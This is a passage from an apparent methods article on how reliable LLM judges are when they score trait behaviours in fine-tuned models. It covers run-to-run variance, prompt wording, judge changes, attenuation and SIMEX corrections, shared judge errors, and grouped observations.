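*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models as judges three times each, with the same prompts and settings. It measured agreement across runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In one task (SummaC), the judge decided whether a summary was consistent with its source. In another (MT-Bench), it chose the better of two conversations or declared a tie.

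| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy on summaries, one run | Majority of three runs | Without random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of the conversations. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly consistent for coherence and factual accuracy, but all three judges were inconsistent for fluency.

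Taking the majority verdict improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off random sampling hurts accuracy, but the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the usual variation between runs. The safer conclusion is that switching off random sampling makes a judge repeat the same errors.

A judge's consistency depends heavily on its sampling settings. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 (almost no randomness), but as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored answers to 29 questions 50 times. A single score had a reliability of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five scores would raise these to 0.87 and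 0.94. Averaging is easy, but it reduces only the error that changes from call to call.

### Changing the wording of the prompt

A judge that repeats itself perfectly may still give different scores when the instructions change slightly. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested this with seven judges at temperature 0. They used four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the quality of each response and the behavior of each prompt version together. The probability that response $j$ gets a score of at least $k$ under version $p$ is

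$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of the response, $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the prompt version separates good responses from bad ones, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of scoring at least $k$.

Choi and colleagues derive two measures from this model. For the first, they calculate how much estimated quality varies among responses with the same score, and then how much that variation differs between prompt versions, relative to its average. They accept differences of up to 10 percent. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variance in estimated quality that is not due to uncertainty in the estimates. They require it to be at least 0.70.

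No judge met both standards on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, the first measure was 6 percent for GPT-4o and 60 percent for GPT-4o-mini. When judges rated images, marginal reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96), but the prompt versions differed by 16 to 132 percent. The larger of two Qwen3 models did better on all four criteria for summaries but worse on three of five criteria for general helpfulness. These results are more mixed than Choi and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are consistently less sensitive to wording in text tasks.

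More detailed instructions made judges less sensitive to wording in most cases. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised marginal reliability to between 0.90 and 0.95 for the three criteria tested. Researchers who score traits can make both changes before collecting data.

### Changing the judge

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how to separate these sources of error with generalizability theory, which divides the variance of scores according to what changed between them. The example uses simulated scores for 120 short texts. Three judge models score each text five times under each of four prompt wordings. The variance has these parts:

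| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between texts | 1.089 |
| Wordings rank the texts differently | 0.052 |
| Judge models rank the texts differently | 0.154 |
| Particular combinations of wording and model do so | 0.072 |
| Repeated runs differ | 0.108 |

A researcher who only repeats one prompt with one judge can't separate the first four parts, so the reliability appears to be $1.367/1.475 = 0.93$. If the results are meant to hold for other wordings and judges, only the first part counts as real, and the reliability of a single score is $1.089/1.475 = 0.74$. Running the same prompt five times raises this only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two judges raise it to 0.88. The data are simulated, so these numbers illustrate the method but provide little evidence about real judges.

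In practice, scores vary more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score the same outputs ten times. Even at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between three different judges was 0.10 to 0.22. The judges also ranked the outputs differently, with average Spearman correlations of 0.43 to 0.68, so they did not differ only in strictness. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between judges contributed more variance than differences between repeated answers from the same model, for all five models tested on MT-Bench.

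A new version of the same judge can change the scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average score changed between the older and newer models in all five pairs compared, by up to 133 points. A uniform shift doesn't affect a correlation if one version scores everything. But if a team's judge changes halfway through and raises scores by 13 points out of 100 for a random half of the datasets, the change adds a variance of $6.5^2$, or about 42. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 10, the reliability then cannot exceed $100/142$, or 0.70, however many responses the team averages. Scoring the same 20 essays before and after each change was enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five shifts.

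### Reliability figures that don't describe the judge

Researchers can compute some reliability statistics from one set of scores, without knowing the correct answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) argues that such statistics can't isolate the judge's errors, because nothing about the judge varies in the data. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which elements each answer contained, and 4.72 percent of its verdicts were wrong.

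Zhu's first argument concerns KR-20, which measures how consistently the checklist elements rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable by this measure. The values are this close partly by chance. Independent errors at the same rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this judge's errors clustered within answers, which raised it again. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

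The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, but people can mistake it for the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. For pass marks of four to seven elements, the judge's decisions were correct 90 to 96 percent of the time, but the index was only 0.52 to 0.74. Because the index is not a probability, it was only 0.54 to 0.68 even for error-free verdicts.

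Livingston–Lewis accuracy, the subject of the third argument, is the probability that an answer would get the result it deserves if the checklist were only a sample of possible elements. This differs from the probability that a decision on the actual checklist is correct. Error-free verdicts scored between 0.75 and 0.85, although every decision on the actual checklist was correct.

The study used one judge and could analyze only 180 of its 210 answers, but the main argument doesn't depend on those details, and it also applies to the marginal reliability that Choi and colleagues use. They take a value below 0.70 as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". All seven of their judges scored below 0.54 when deciding whether a reply was understandable. If nearly all the replies were understandable, a good judge would also get a low value. Zhu recommends comparing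 the judge with known correct answers or varying the wording of its instructions. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. When a judge's reliability averaged 0.87, 90 percent of simulated studies with three wordings gave estimates between 0.67 and 0.99.

### Correcting for attenuation

If the reliabilities are known, the attenuation formula can be reversed:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_X R_Y}}$$

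To estimate the reliability of a trait score, a researcher can split the test prompts into two halves, calculate each dataset's average score on each half, and correlate the halves across datasets. The Spearman–Brown formula with $k = 2$ gives the reliability of the full set. If the halves correlate at 0.80, the full set's reliability is $1.6/1.8 = 0.89$. The same method works for the projections. It misses errors that affect both halves alike, such as those caused by the wording of the judge's instructions. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies this correction to Spearman correlations, notes that it is exact only for Pearson correlations.

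The corrected correlation can fall outside the possible range of −1 to 1. For example, an observed correlation of 0.75 with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 gives a corrected value of 1.12. This can happen because the observed correlation is too high by chance, the reliabilities are underestimated, or the two measurements share errors. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets corrected values beyond ±1 back to the limit, which hides a useful sign of these problems. The same study found that short questionnaires led to underestimated reliabilities, which made the corrections too large.

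The correction is unstable when reliability is low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares LLM judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. When the researchers split the workers into two random halves, the two halves' averages correlated at only 0.049. This implies a reliability of 0.093, so even a perfect measurement would be expected to correlate with the workers' averages at no more than $\sqrt{0.093}$, or about 0.30. The interval for the correlation between halves was 0.010 to 0.087, so this maximum could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.10 could therefore give any value from 0.25 to 0.71, before allowing for uncertainty in the 0.10 itself.

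Correcting a correlation for random error doesn't add evidence. With eight datasets, the observed correlation of 0.59 from the first example has a Fisher interval from −0.20 to 0.91. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.54}$ moves the estimate to 0.80 and the interval to −0.27 to 1.24. The result is still not significant, and more than a quarter of the corrected interval lies outside the range of positive correlations, 0 to 1. A paper should report the observed correlation first and the corrected one beside it, with both reliabilities.

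A correlation may also be low for reasons other than noise. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so correcting for noise would barely narrow the gap. The groups seem to have judged different qualities in the summaries.

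### Simulation–extrapolation

The simple formula doesn't cover regressions with several noisy predictors, but simulation–extrapolation (SIMEX) does. The researcher adds increasing amounts of random noise to the predictors, repeats the regression each time, and records how the coefficients change. The researcher then extends that trend backwards to estimate what the coefficients would be without any error in the predictors.

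A predictor with a reliability of 0.6 and a true slope of 1 has an observed slope of 0.60. Doubling the error variance lowers the slope to 0.43, and tripling it lowers the slope to 0.33. A quadratic curve through these three points reaches 0.85 at zero error, while a straight line through the first two reaches 0.77. Extrapolating to zero error therefore removes much of the attenuation, but the result depends on the curve used.

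*What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) used SIMEX in a study of 16,940 responses from 343 research interviews. GPT-5.4 rated how much each response contributed to the study's published findings, along with seven characteristics such as clarity and relevance to the research question. Clarity didn't predict a response's contribution, but noise could have hidden a real effect, because clarity was also the characteristic on which the judge agreed least with people (an alpha of 0.61, compared with up to 0.87 for others).

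After SIMEX, clarity still had no significant effect (p = 0.72), and relevance to the research question was still the strongest predictor. But three of the seven previously significant characteristics, including spontaneity, lost significance. This can happen because noise doesn't always weaken a coefficient when there are several predictors. If the judge measures relevance imperfectly, the coefficient for a related characteristic can include part of relevance's effect, and correcting the error removes that part.

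Ivey and colleagues also rescored all the responses with Gemini 3.1 Pro and with two rewritten sets of prompts. Relevance was the strongest predictor every time, and clarity was insignificant in three of the four versions. These checks cover changes in wording and judge, which added random noise can't simulate. But in each version a single model rated both the characteristics and the outcome, so its errors in the two may be related. SIMEX, as used here, assumes they are independent.

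## When can a judge make a correlation look stronger than it is?

A judge can make a correlation look stronger than it is when the same error enters both measurements. Random errors weaken a correlation on average, because errors in one measurement are unrelated to errors in the other. Shared errors can easily arise with trait directions, because researchers often use one judge both to select the responses that define a direction and to score the behavior that the direction should predict.

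### One error in two measurements

Suppose a judge gives high sycophancy scores to any enthusiastic answer, whether or not it flatters anyone. If researchers use this judge to filter the responses from which they compute a sycophancy direction, they will keep too many enthusiastic ones, and the direction will point partly toward enthusiasm. The same judge will also overrate every fine-tuned model that writes enthusiastically. Projection and trait score will therefore rise together across datasets that differ only in how enthusiastic they make the model.

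With $R_X$ and $R_Y$ again as the two reliabilities, let $s_X$ and $s_Y$ be the shares of variance due to a common error. If the common error is unrelated to the true values and pushes both measurements the same way, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_X R_Y} + \sqrt{s_X s_Y}$$

The first term is the attenuation formula, and the second doesn't depend on the true correlation. If two quantities are unrelated and a shared error makes up 30 percent of the variance of each, they will correlate at $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.3} = 0.30$. With 100 independent datasets, that correlation has a p-value of about 0.002.

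When the quantities really are related, error in the scores weakens the observed correlation, but error common to both scores strengthens it. If the variance in each score is 60 percent real and 30 percent common error, a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.60, while a true correlation of 0.80 appears as 0.78.

Averaging more responses makes the problem worse. Suppose two quantities are unrelated, and the variance in each one's measurements is 40 percent real, 30 percent error shared by both measurements and 30 percent random error. Averaging away the random error raises the shared error's portion of the variance from 30 percent to 30/70, so the correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.43. Correcting for attenuation has the same effect if reliability is estimated by comparing two halves of the prompts, because that estimate includes the shared error as reliable variance. Both reliabilities are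 then 0.70, and the corrected correlation is $0.30/0.70$, or 0.43.

### How much the judge shapes the direction

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for both jobs, then repeated the extraction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. For each of the four traits, the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Evil directions extracted with three different prompt formats had similarities below 0.5 with each other. In this pipeline, the prompts affect the direction far more than the judge does, probably because they already separate the two groups of responses and the judge only removes failures. The test can't detect a misreading that both judges share.

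Researchers can also compute the direction without a judge. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had a model write a response and then read the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations between the two readings gives the directions. Because no judge chooses the responses, a judge's misreading can't affect the directions.

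A judge can also share errors with the measure it's compared to when that measure doesn't use a trait direction. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behavior, then had three LLM judges and 151 people rate answers that the models had written. For responsiveness (roughly, how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings, although the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.59. The correlation between self-descriptions and judges' ratings remained after adjusting for length and formatting.

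This evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has an uncorrected p-value of 0.04 and responsiveness was one of five traits. Still, a researcher who used only LLM judges would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well.

### Halo effects between traits

A rater's general impression of a response can influence the scores it gives for several traits, which psychologists call a halo effect. For example, a judge that rates an answer as evil may also rate it as more impolite than it is. The two traits will then seem to rise and fall together, and a direction for one will seem to predict the other.

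Sunkavalli measured halo in LLM judges that graded essays on several criteria. Halo here is the correlation between scores on different criteria that remains after accounting for the essay's quality. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. In the planned comparison, average halo was 0.26 for judges and 0.15 for trained people, but the judges had graded Portuguese essays and the people English ones. When the judges graded the same English essays as the people, on the same criteria, the people showed more halo. On one set of essays, halo was 0.19 for the median judge and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37 for the median judge and 0.53 and 0.59 for the people.

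There is therefore no good evidence that LLM judges are more prone to halo than trained people, but they do show it. Asking for each criterion in a separate call cut the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls as its main method to reduce halo.

### Scores at 0 or 100, and responses that disappear

Judges often use only a small part of a 0-to-100 scale. In one of the tests by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, evil scores averaged 47.8 with a standard deviation of 48.8. The maximum possible with that average is 50.0, so nearly every response scored close to 0 or 100. The average was near 50 because the judge rated about half of the responses very evil and nearly all the others barely evil or not evil at all. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different values, so the share of responses below a cutoff of 30 depended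 mostly on how often it gave one particular score.

A judge score that starts at zero can only rise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports average judge scores close to zero before steering in every setting, which it counts as a floor effect. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model's underlying tendency to show a trait up or down with equal probability on each prompt, by 10 points for a small dataset and 40 points for a large one. The average change is zero in both cases, but scores can't fall below zero, so the recorded averages rise by 5 and 20 points. Trait scores will then correlate with anything that measures how much the model changed.

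The top of the scale causes the opposite problem. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if its average score is at least 70 before steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points, so it counts as "natural" however strongly steering affects the model. The scale could therefore account for part of their finding that steering mainly changes traits a model doesn't show by default.

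Researchers also discard responses, usually because the judge scored them as incoherent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) excludes responses with a coherence score of 50 or less, and any for which the judge returned a label such as "refusal" instead of a number. Such rules are sensible, since an incoherent response shouldn't count as misaligned advice, but they shrink the denominator of the misalignment rate. Suppose three checkpoints each produce 10 coherent, misaligned responses out of 100, while the total number of coherent responses falls from 100 to 50 to 25. The reported misalignment rate rises from 10 to 20 to 40 percent, so anything that tracks the model's loss of coherence will seem to predict misalignment.

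Counting the discarded responses as harmless gives 10 percent at all three checkpoints, but it would also make a model that writes only gibberish look perfectly safe. Reporting both rates and the number of discarded responses is best. Coherence scores can also show whether a drop in misaligned responses is due to incoherence. When Nadaf removed a set of trait directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned responses fell from 27.7 percent to zero while average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so incoherence can't explain that drop.

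### Consistent judges that are wrong

In Sunkavalli's audit of 12 judges, one scored the Portuguese essays an average of 30 points above the human reference on a 1,000-point scale, and another scored them 189 points below it. All 12 still correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference in strictness doesn't affect a correlation. Repeating the scores didn't correct these errors. Nine judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single call and the other three with two, but Sunkavalli describes them as "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction".

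Only errors that vary from essay to essay affect a correlation. The variance due to judges disagreeing about particular essays was 3,471, compared with 1,877 for differences between repeated calls. Averaging three calls cuts the second figure to 626 and leaves the first unchanged. Disagreements between judges about particular essays make up about 17 percent of the variance in a typical judge's scores. If a predictor contained the same error in the same proportion, that alone would add 0.17 to the correlation. Errors common to all 12 judges would add to this, since the calculation counts them as real differences between essays.

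The Portuguese reference scores came from websites that correct practice essays, so they contain errors, and the correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 probably understate how good the judges are. Two trained raters scored each English essay. The best judge on each set correlated with one rater at 0.51 to 0.69, while the two raters correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found a much wider gap with two small models that run on a local computer. Each model scored 300 short responses three times, and nine people scored the same responses.

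| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score (0–100 scale) | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The two judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.531, more than either judge's scores did with people's. If the human average were the truth and the judges' errors were unrelated, the expected correlation would be only $0.275 \times 0.340 = 0.09$. Controlling for the human score leaves a partial correlation of 0.48, so much of the judges' agreement came from something that people didn't see in the responses.

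In this study, ratings from any two of the nine people correlated at 0.967 on average, which is unusually high for open-ended text. If they didn't work independently, their average is a weaker reference than it looks. The judges are also small and old, and the responses came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so we can infer little about current judges from the exact figures. But as in the essay audit, repeated scores agree far better with each other than with people's ratings.

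### What agreement on clear pairs proves

People agreed with the judge used by Moskvoretskii and colleagues 91 percent of the time, but each pair had one response that scored below 20 and one that scored above 70, and even a mediocre judge would do well on such pairs. Suppose judge and human scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.70. People will then agree with the judge on 92 percent of pairs whose responses are two standard deviations apart on the judge's scale, but on only 75 percent of pairs drawn at random.

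The check shows that the judge can tell extreme cases apart. It doesn't show how well the judge scores responses between 20 and 70, or whether it correctly ranks several fine-tuned models whose averages differ by a few points.

*PERSONA* (2026) describes a better validation. For each of ten traits, the judge's scores correlated at more than 0.87 with the average rating of three experts. The study collected 60 ratings per trait, or 20 responses if all three experts rated the same ones. The Fisher interval around the average correlation of 0.91 would then run from 0.78 to 0.96. Even if the true correlation were 0.91, the experts' ratings would leave 17 percent of the variance in the judge's scores unexplained, and some of that could be error that the scores share with a projection.

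### What a second judge adds

Many researchers validate one judge with another. Zeng and colleagues compared their judge, gpt-oss-20b, with GPT-4.1-mini on three traits, found similar curves, and then used gpt-oss-20b to score all 53 traits. They sensibly used a third model's responses for the comparison, so the judge wasn't grading its own work. In the main study, however, gpt-oss-20b was one of the two models tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, because they mark wrong answers as right when they would have given the same ones.

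Agreement between judges is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes, which researchers can find out by comparing the judges' verdicts with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human answers per question. Kohli used a standard formula for the effective number of judges,

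$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when the nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Kohli chose many questions on which people themselves disagree, which probably makes unanimous errors more common than on clear-cut questions.

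More accurate judges may share even more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies hardly helped. Across six frontier judges, the average error correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within one. It was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open one.

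These figures suggest that a second judge is more useful when one judge is used to build the direction and the other to score the behavior. If each judge's error makes up 30 percent of the variance on its side and the errors correlate at 0.56, the false correlation falls from 0.30 to $0.30 \times 0.56 = 0.17$. With an error correlation of 0.07, it falls to 0.02, although a weaker judge also adds more random error. These error correlations come from choices between pairs of responses, so they are only a rough guide to trait scores.

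If a correlation persists after switching to a different judge, it didn't come from the first judge's peculiarities, such as the scores it gives most often, its particular version, or any bias toward its own model family's writing. If the correlation drops sharply, shared error in the original analysis is a likely reason. Neither result shows that the judges measure what people mean by the trait, which only human labels can test.

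### Correcting a rate with human labels

Suppose a judge makes a yes-or-no decision about whether each response shows a trait. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of responses with the trait that it flags. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of responses without the trait that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge will flag a share

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for the true rate and estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from responses that people have labeled:

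$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1 - \hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1 - \hat q_0)}$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 flags 48 percent of responses, the implied true rate is $(0.48 - 0.3)/0.6 = 0.30$. The uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below 75 percent and too low when it is above.

The correction also shows how uncertain the result is. If the judge scored 1,000 responses, the ordinary interval around 48 percent is 45 to 51 percent. With 100 human labels for each kind of response, the interval Lee and colleagues recommend is 17 to 41 percent. They suggest starting with a few labels of each kind, then adding the rest where they reduce uncertainty most. Here that means labeling more responses without the trait, because about three quarters of the variance comes from estimating the specificity.

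The same correction can distort comparisons between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the effect of estimating a judge's accuracy once and applying that estimate to several models. Suppose models A and B both show a trait in 30 percent of responses, and the judge's sensitivity ($q_1$) is 0.9 for both. Its specificity ($q_0$) is 0.7 for A but 0.5 for B, perhaps because B's harmless answers resemble the trait in style. The judge then flags 48 percent of A's responses and 62 percent of B's. Correcting both with A's accuracy figures gives 30 and 53 percent, which widens the false difference from 14 points to 23. This happens because the correction divides the difference by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0.6 here. A worse judge would have a smaller $J$ and magnify the difference further.

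Fiedler found larger mismatches than this on biology questions from an exam benchmark. With Mistral Large as the judge, $J$ was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. With Gemma 4 31B, it was 0.18 and 0.53. In one comparison, the shared correction gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, with an interval for the difference. Fine-tuned copies of one model may need the same check, since fine-tuning can change their style in ways that affect the judge.

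### Why correcting the averages doesn't correct the correlation

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for every dataset, the correction subtracts one constant from all the rates and divides them by another. A Pearson correlation doesn't change when this happens, so the corrected rates correlate with the projection exactly as the uncorrected ones did. If the judge's error grows with the projection, correcting the overall average leaves the false correlation in place:

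| Dataset | Projection | Human score | Judge's score | Judge's score minus its average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| **Average** | | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| **Correlation with the projection** | | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

What the researcher needs is the judge's average error at each value of the predictor, which *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) writes as a function $b(x)$. In the table, the error rises by 5 points for each unit of projection. Subtracting that slope from the slope of the judge's scores gives

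$$\hat\beta = \hat\beta_{\text{judge}} - \hat\beta_{\text{error}} = 5 - 5 = 0$$

The first slope can use every response the judge scored, while the second needs human labels. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains the method for averages, where you take the judge's average over many responses and add the average of human score minus judge score on a labeled sample. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) points to versions for regression slopes. Converting the slope to a correlation also requires a corrected estimate of how much the true scores vary.

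The labeled sample has to cover the whole range of projections and every dataset or model in the comparison. If labels came from only two of eight datasets, the slope of the error would be estimated from only two points. The people who label responses should not see the judge's scores or the projections. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that reference labels can share the judges' biases, in which case the correction fails without any sign. Human labels don't add datasets, so the uncertainty from having only eight remains.

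Researchers should choose the responses at random, with known probabilities. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that a convenience sample gives the wrong error rates when the errors are related to another score. A judge's errors may be related to a projection in this way. A simple random sample is valid but can be wasteful. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13 percent of job postings have the feature of interest and the language model misses 55 percent of them, so 250 random postings contain only about 18 misses. Researchers can sample suspicious cases more often, as long as they give those cases proportionally less weight in the analysis.

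The more closely a judge's scores track human scores, the fewer human labels a study needs. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the judge reduces the number needed by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation between judge and human scores. A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces it by about 81 percent, and a correlation of 0.5 by about 25 percent. With very few labels, a poor judge can make estimates worse than they would be with human labels alone. For normally distributed scores and $n$ human labels, *No Free Lunch* (2025) puts the minimum useful correlation at $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.35 for ten labels.

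*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that regressions on uncorrected model labels showed relationships that didn't exist in 30 to 38 percent of cases, instead of the intended 5 percent. One correction method brought the rate back to 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels. But with 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones, so a team that can collect that many may do better to leave the judge out of the test.

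## How many independent observations do checkpoints, seeds and models supply?

Related observations aren't independent, even when their trait scores are accurate. A study's hundreds of checkpoints may come from only a few dozen runs, a dozen combinations of model and dataset, and three datasets. Which of these numbers matters most for a confidence interval depends on whether the researchers want to draw conclusions about new runs, models or data.

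### From ponds to tokens

The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced the term pseudo-replication in 1984, for field experiments in which researchers counted samples from one site as independent. Suppose an ecologist warms one pond, leaves another alone, and measures the algae in 50 water samples from each. The samples give a precise estimate of the difference in algae between the two ponds. But any two ponds differ somewhat, so with one pond per condition the ecologist can't tell whether warming caused the difference.

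For computing experiments, Krishnamachari recommends summarizing each independent run by one number and basing the statistics on those summaries.

Data from language models usually have several layers of grouping:

| Observations | Grouped by | What members of a group share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Response | Topic, wording, and much of the preceding text |
| Responses | Prompt | The question, and how strongly it invites the trait |
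| Checkpoints | Run | Starting model, random seed, order of the training examples |
| Runs | Dataset | Content and style of the training examples |
| Models | Family | Training text, methods, sometimes the parameters themselves |

Ignoring how tokens are grouped into responses can make a chance correlation look highly significant. Suppose a researcher correlates two quantities across the tokens of 20 responses, each 1,000 tokens long. The correlation is +0.5 within 11 responses and −0.5 within the other nine, and each quantity has the same mean and variance in every response. Pooling the 20,000 tokens gives a correlation of 0.05 with a p-value of about $10^{-12}$, yet the pooled correlation would have been zero if one of the 11 positive responses had been negative. A sign test, which treats each response as one observation, gives a p-value of 0.82.

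### Tracing tokens to their response

Tokens from the same response can resemble each other very strongly. In one demonstration, a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, answered 50 multiple-choice questions, which produced layer 10 activations for more than 10,000 tokens. A simple linear classifier identified which of the 50 responses a token came from more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. This accuracy comes from five-fold cross-validation, which fits the classifier on four fifths of the tokens and tests it on the rest.

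This is a serious problem when testing, for example, whether activations reveal that the model's final answer will be wrong. All tokens of a response have the same label, "right" or "wrong", so a classifier that recognizes the response can reproduce the label it was fitted on. Even with labels assigned by coin flip, a classifier that recognized the response for 90 percent of tokens and guessed on the rest would score about $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 95$ percent.

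Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping all tokens of a response in the same fold, so the classifier is tested only on unseen responses. With coin-flip labels, its expected accuracy falls to 50 percent. The classifier can still learn peculiarities of its training responses that don't generalize. Using one token per response, or averaging over each response, is a simple way to reduce that problem.

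The groups have to match the claim. A claim about new prompts requires keeping all responses to the same prompt in the same group, and a claim about new datasets requires holding out whole datasets.

### The effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the related ones. Let there be $n$ observations in groups of $m$, each observation with variance $\sigma^2$. Two observations from the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, and observations from different groups are independent. The sum over one group then has $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, so its variance is

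$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

The overall mean adds up $n/m$ such sums and divides by $n$. Its variance is therefore

$$\frac{n}{m} \cdot \frac{m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The mean of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent observations has a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

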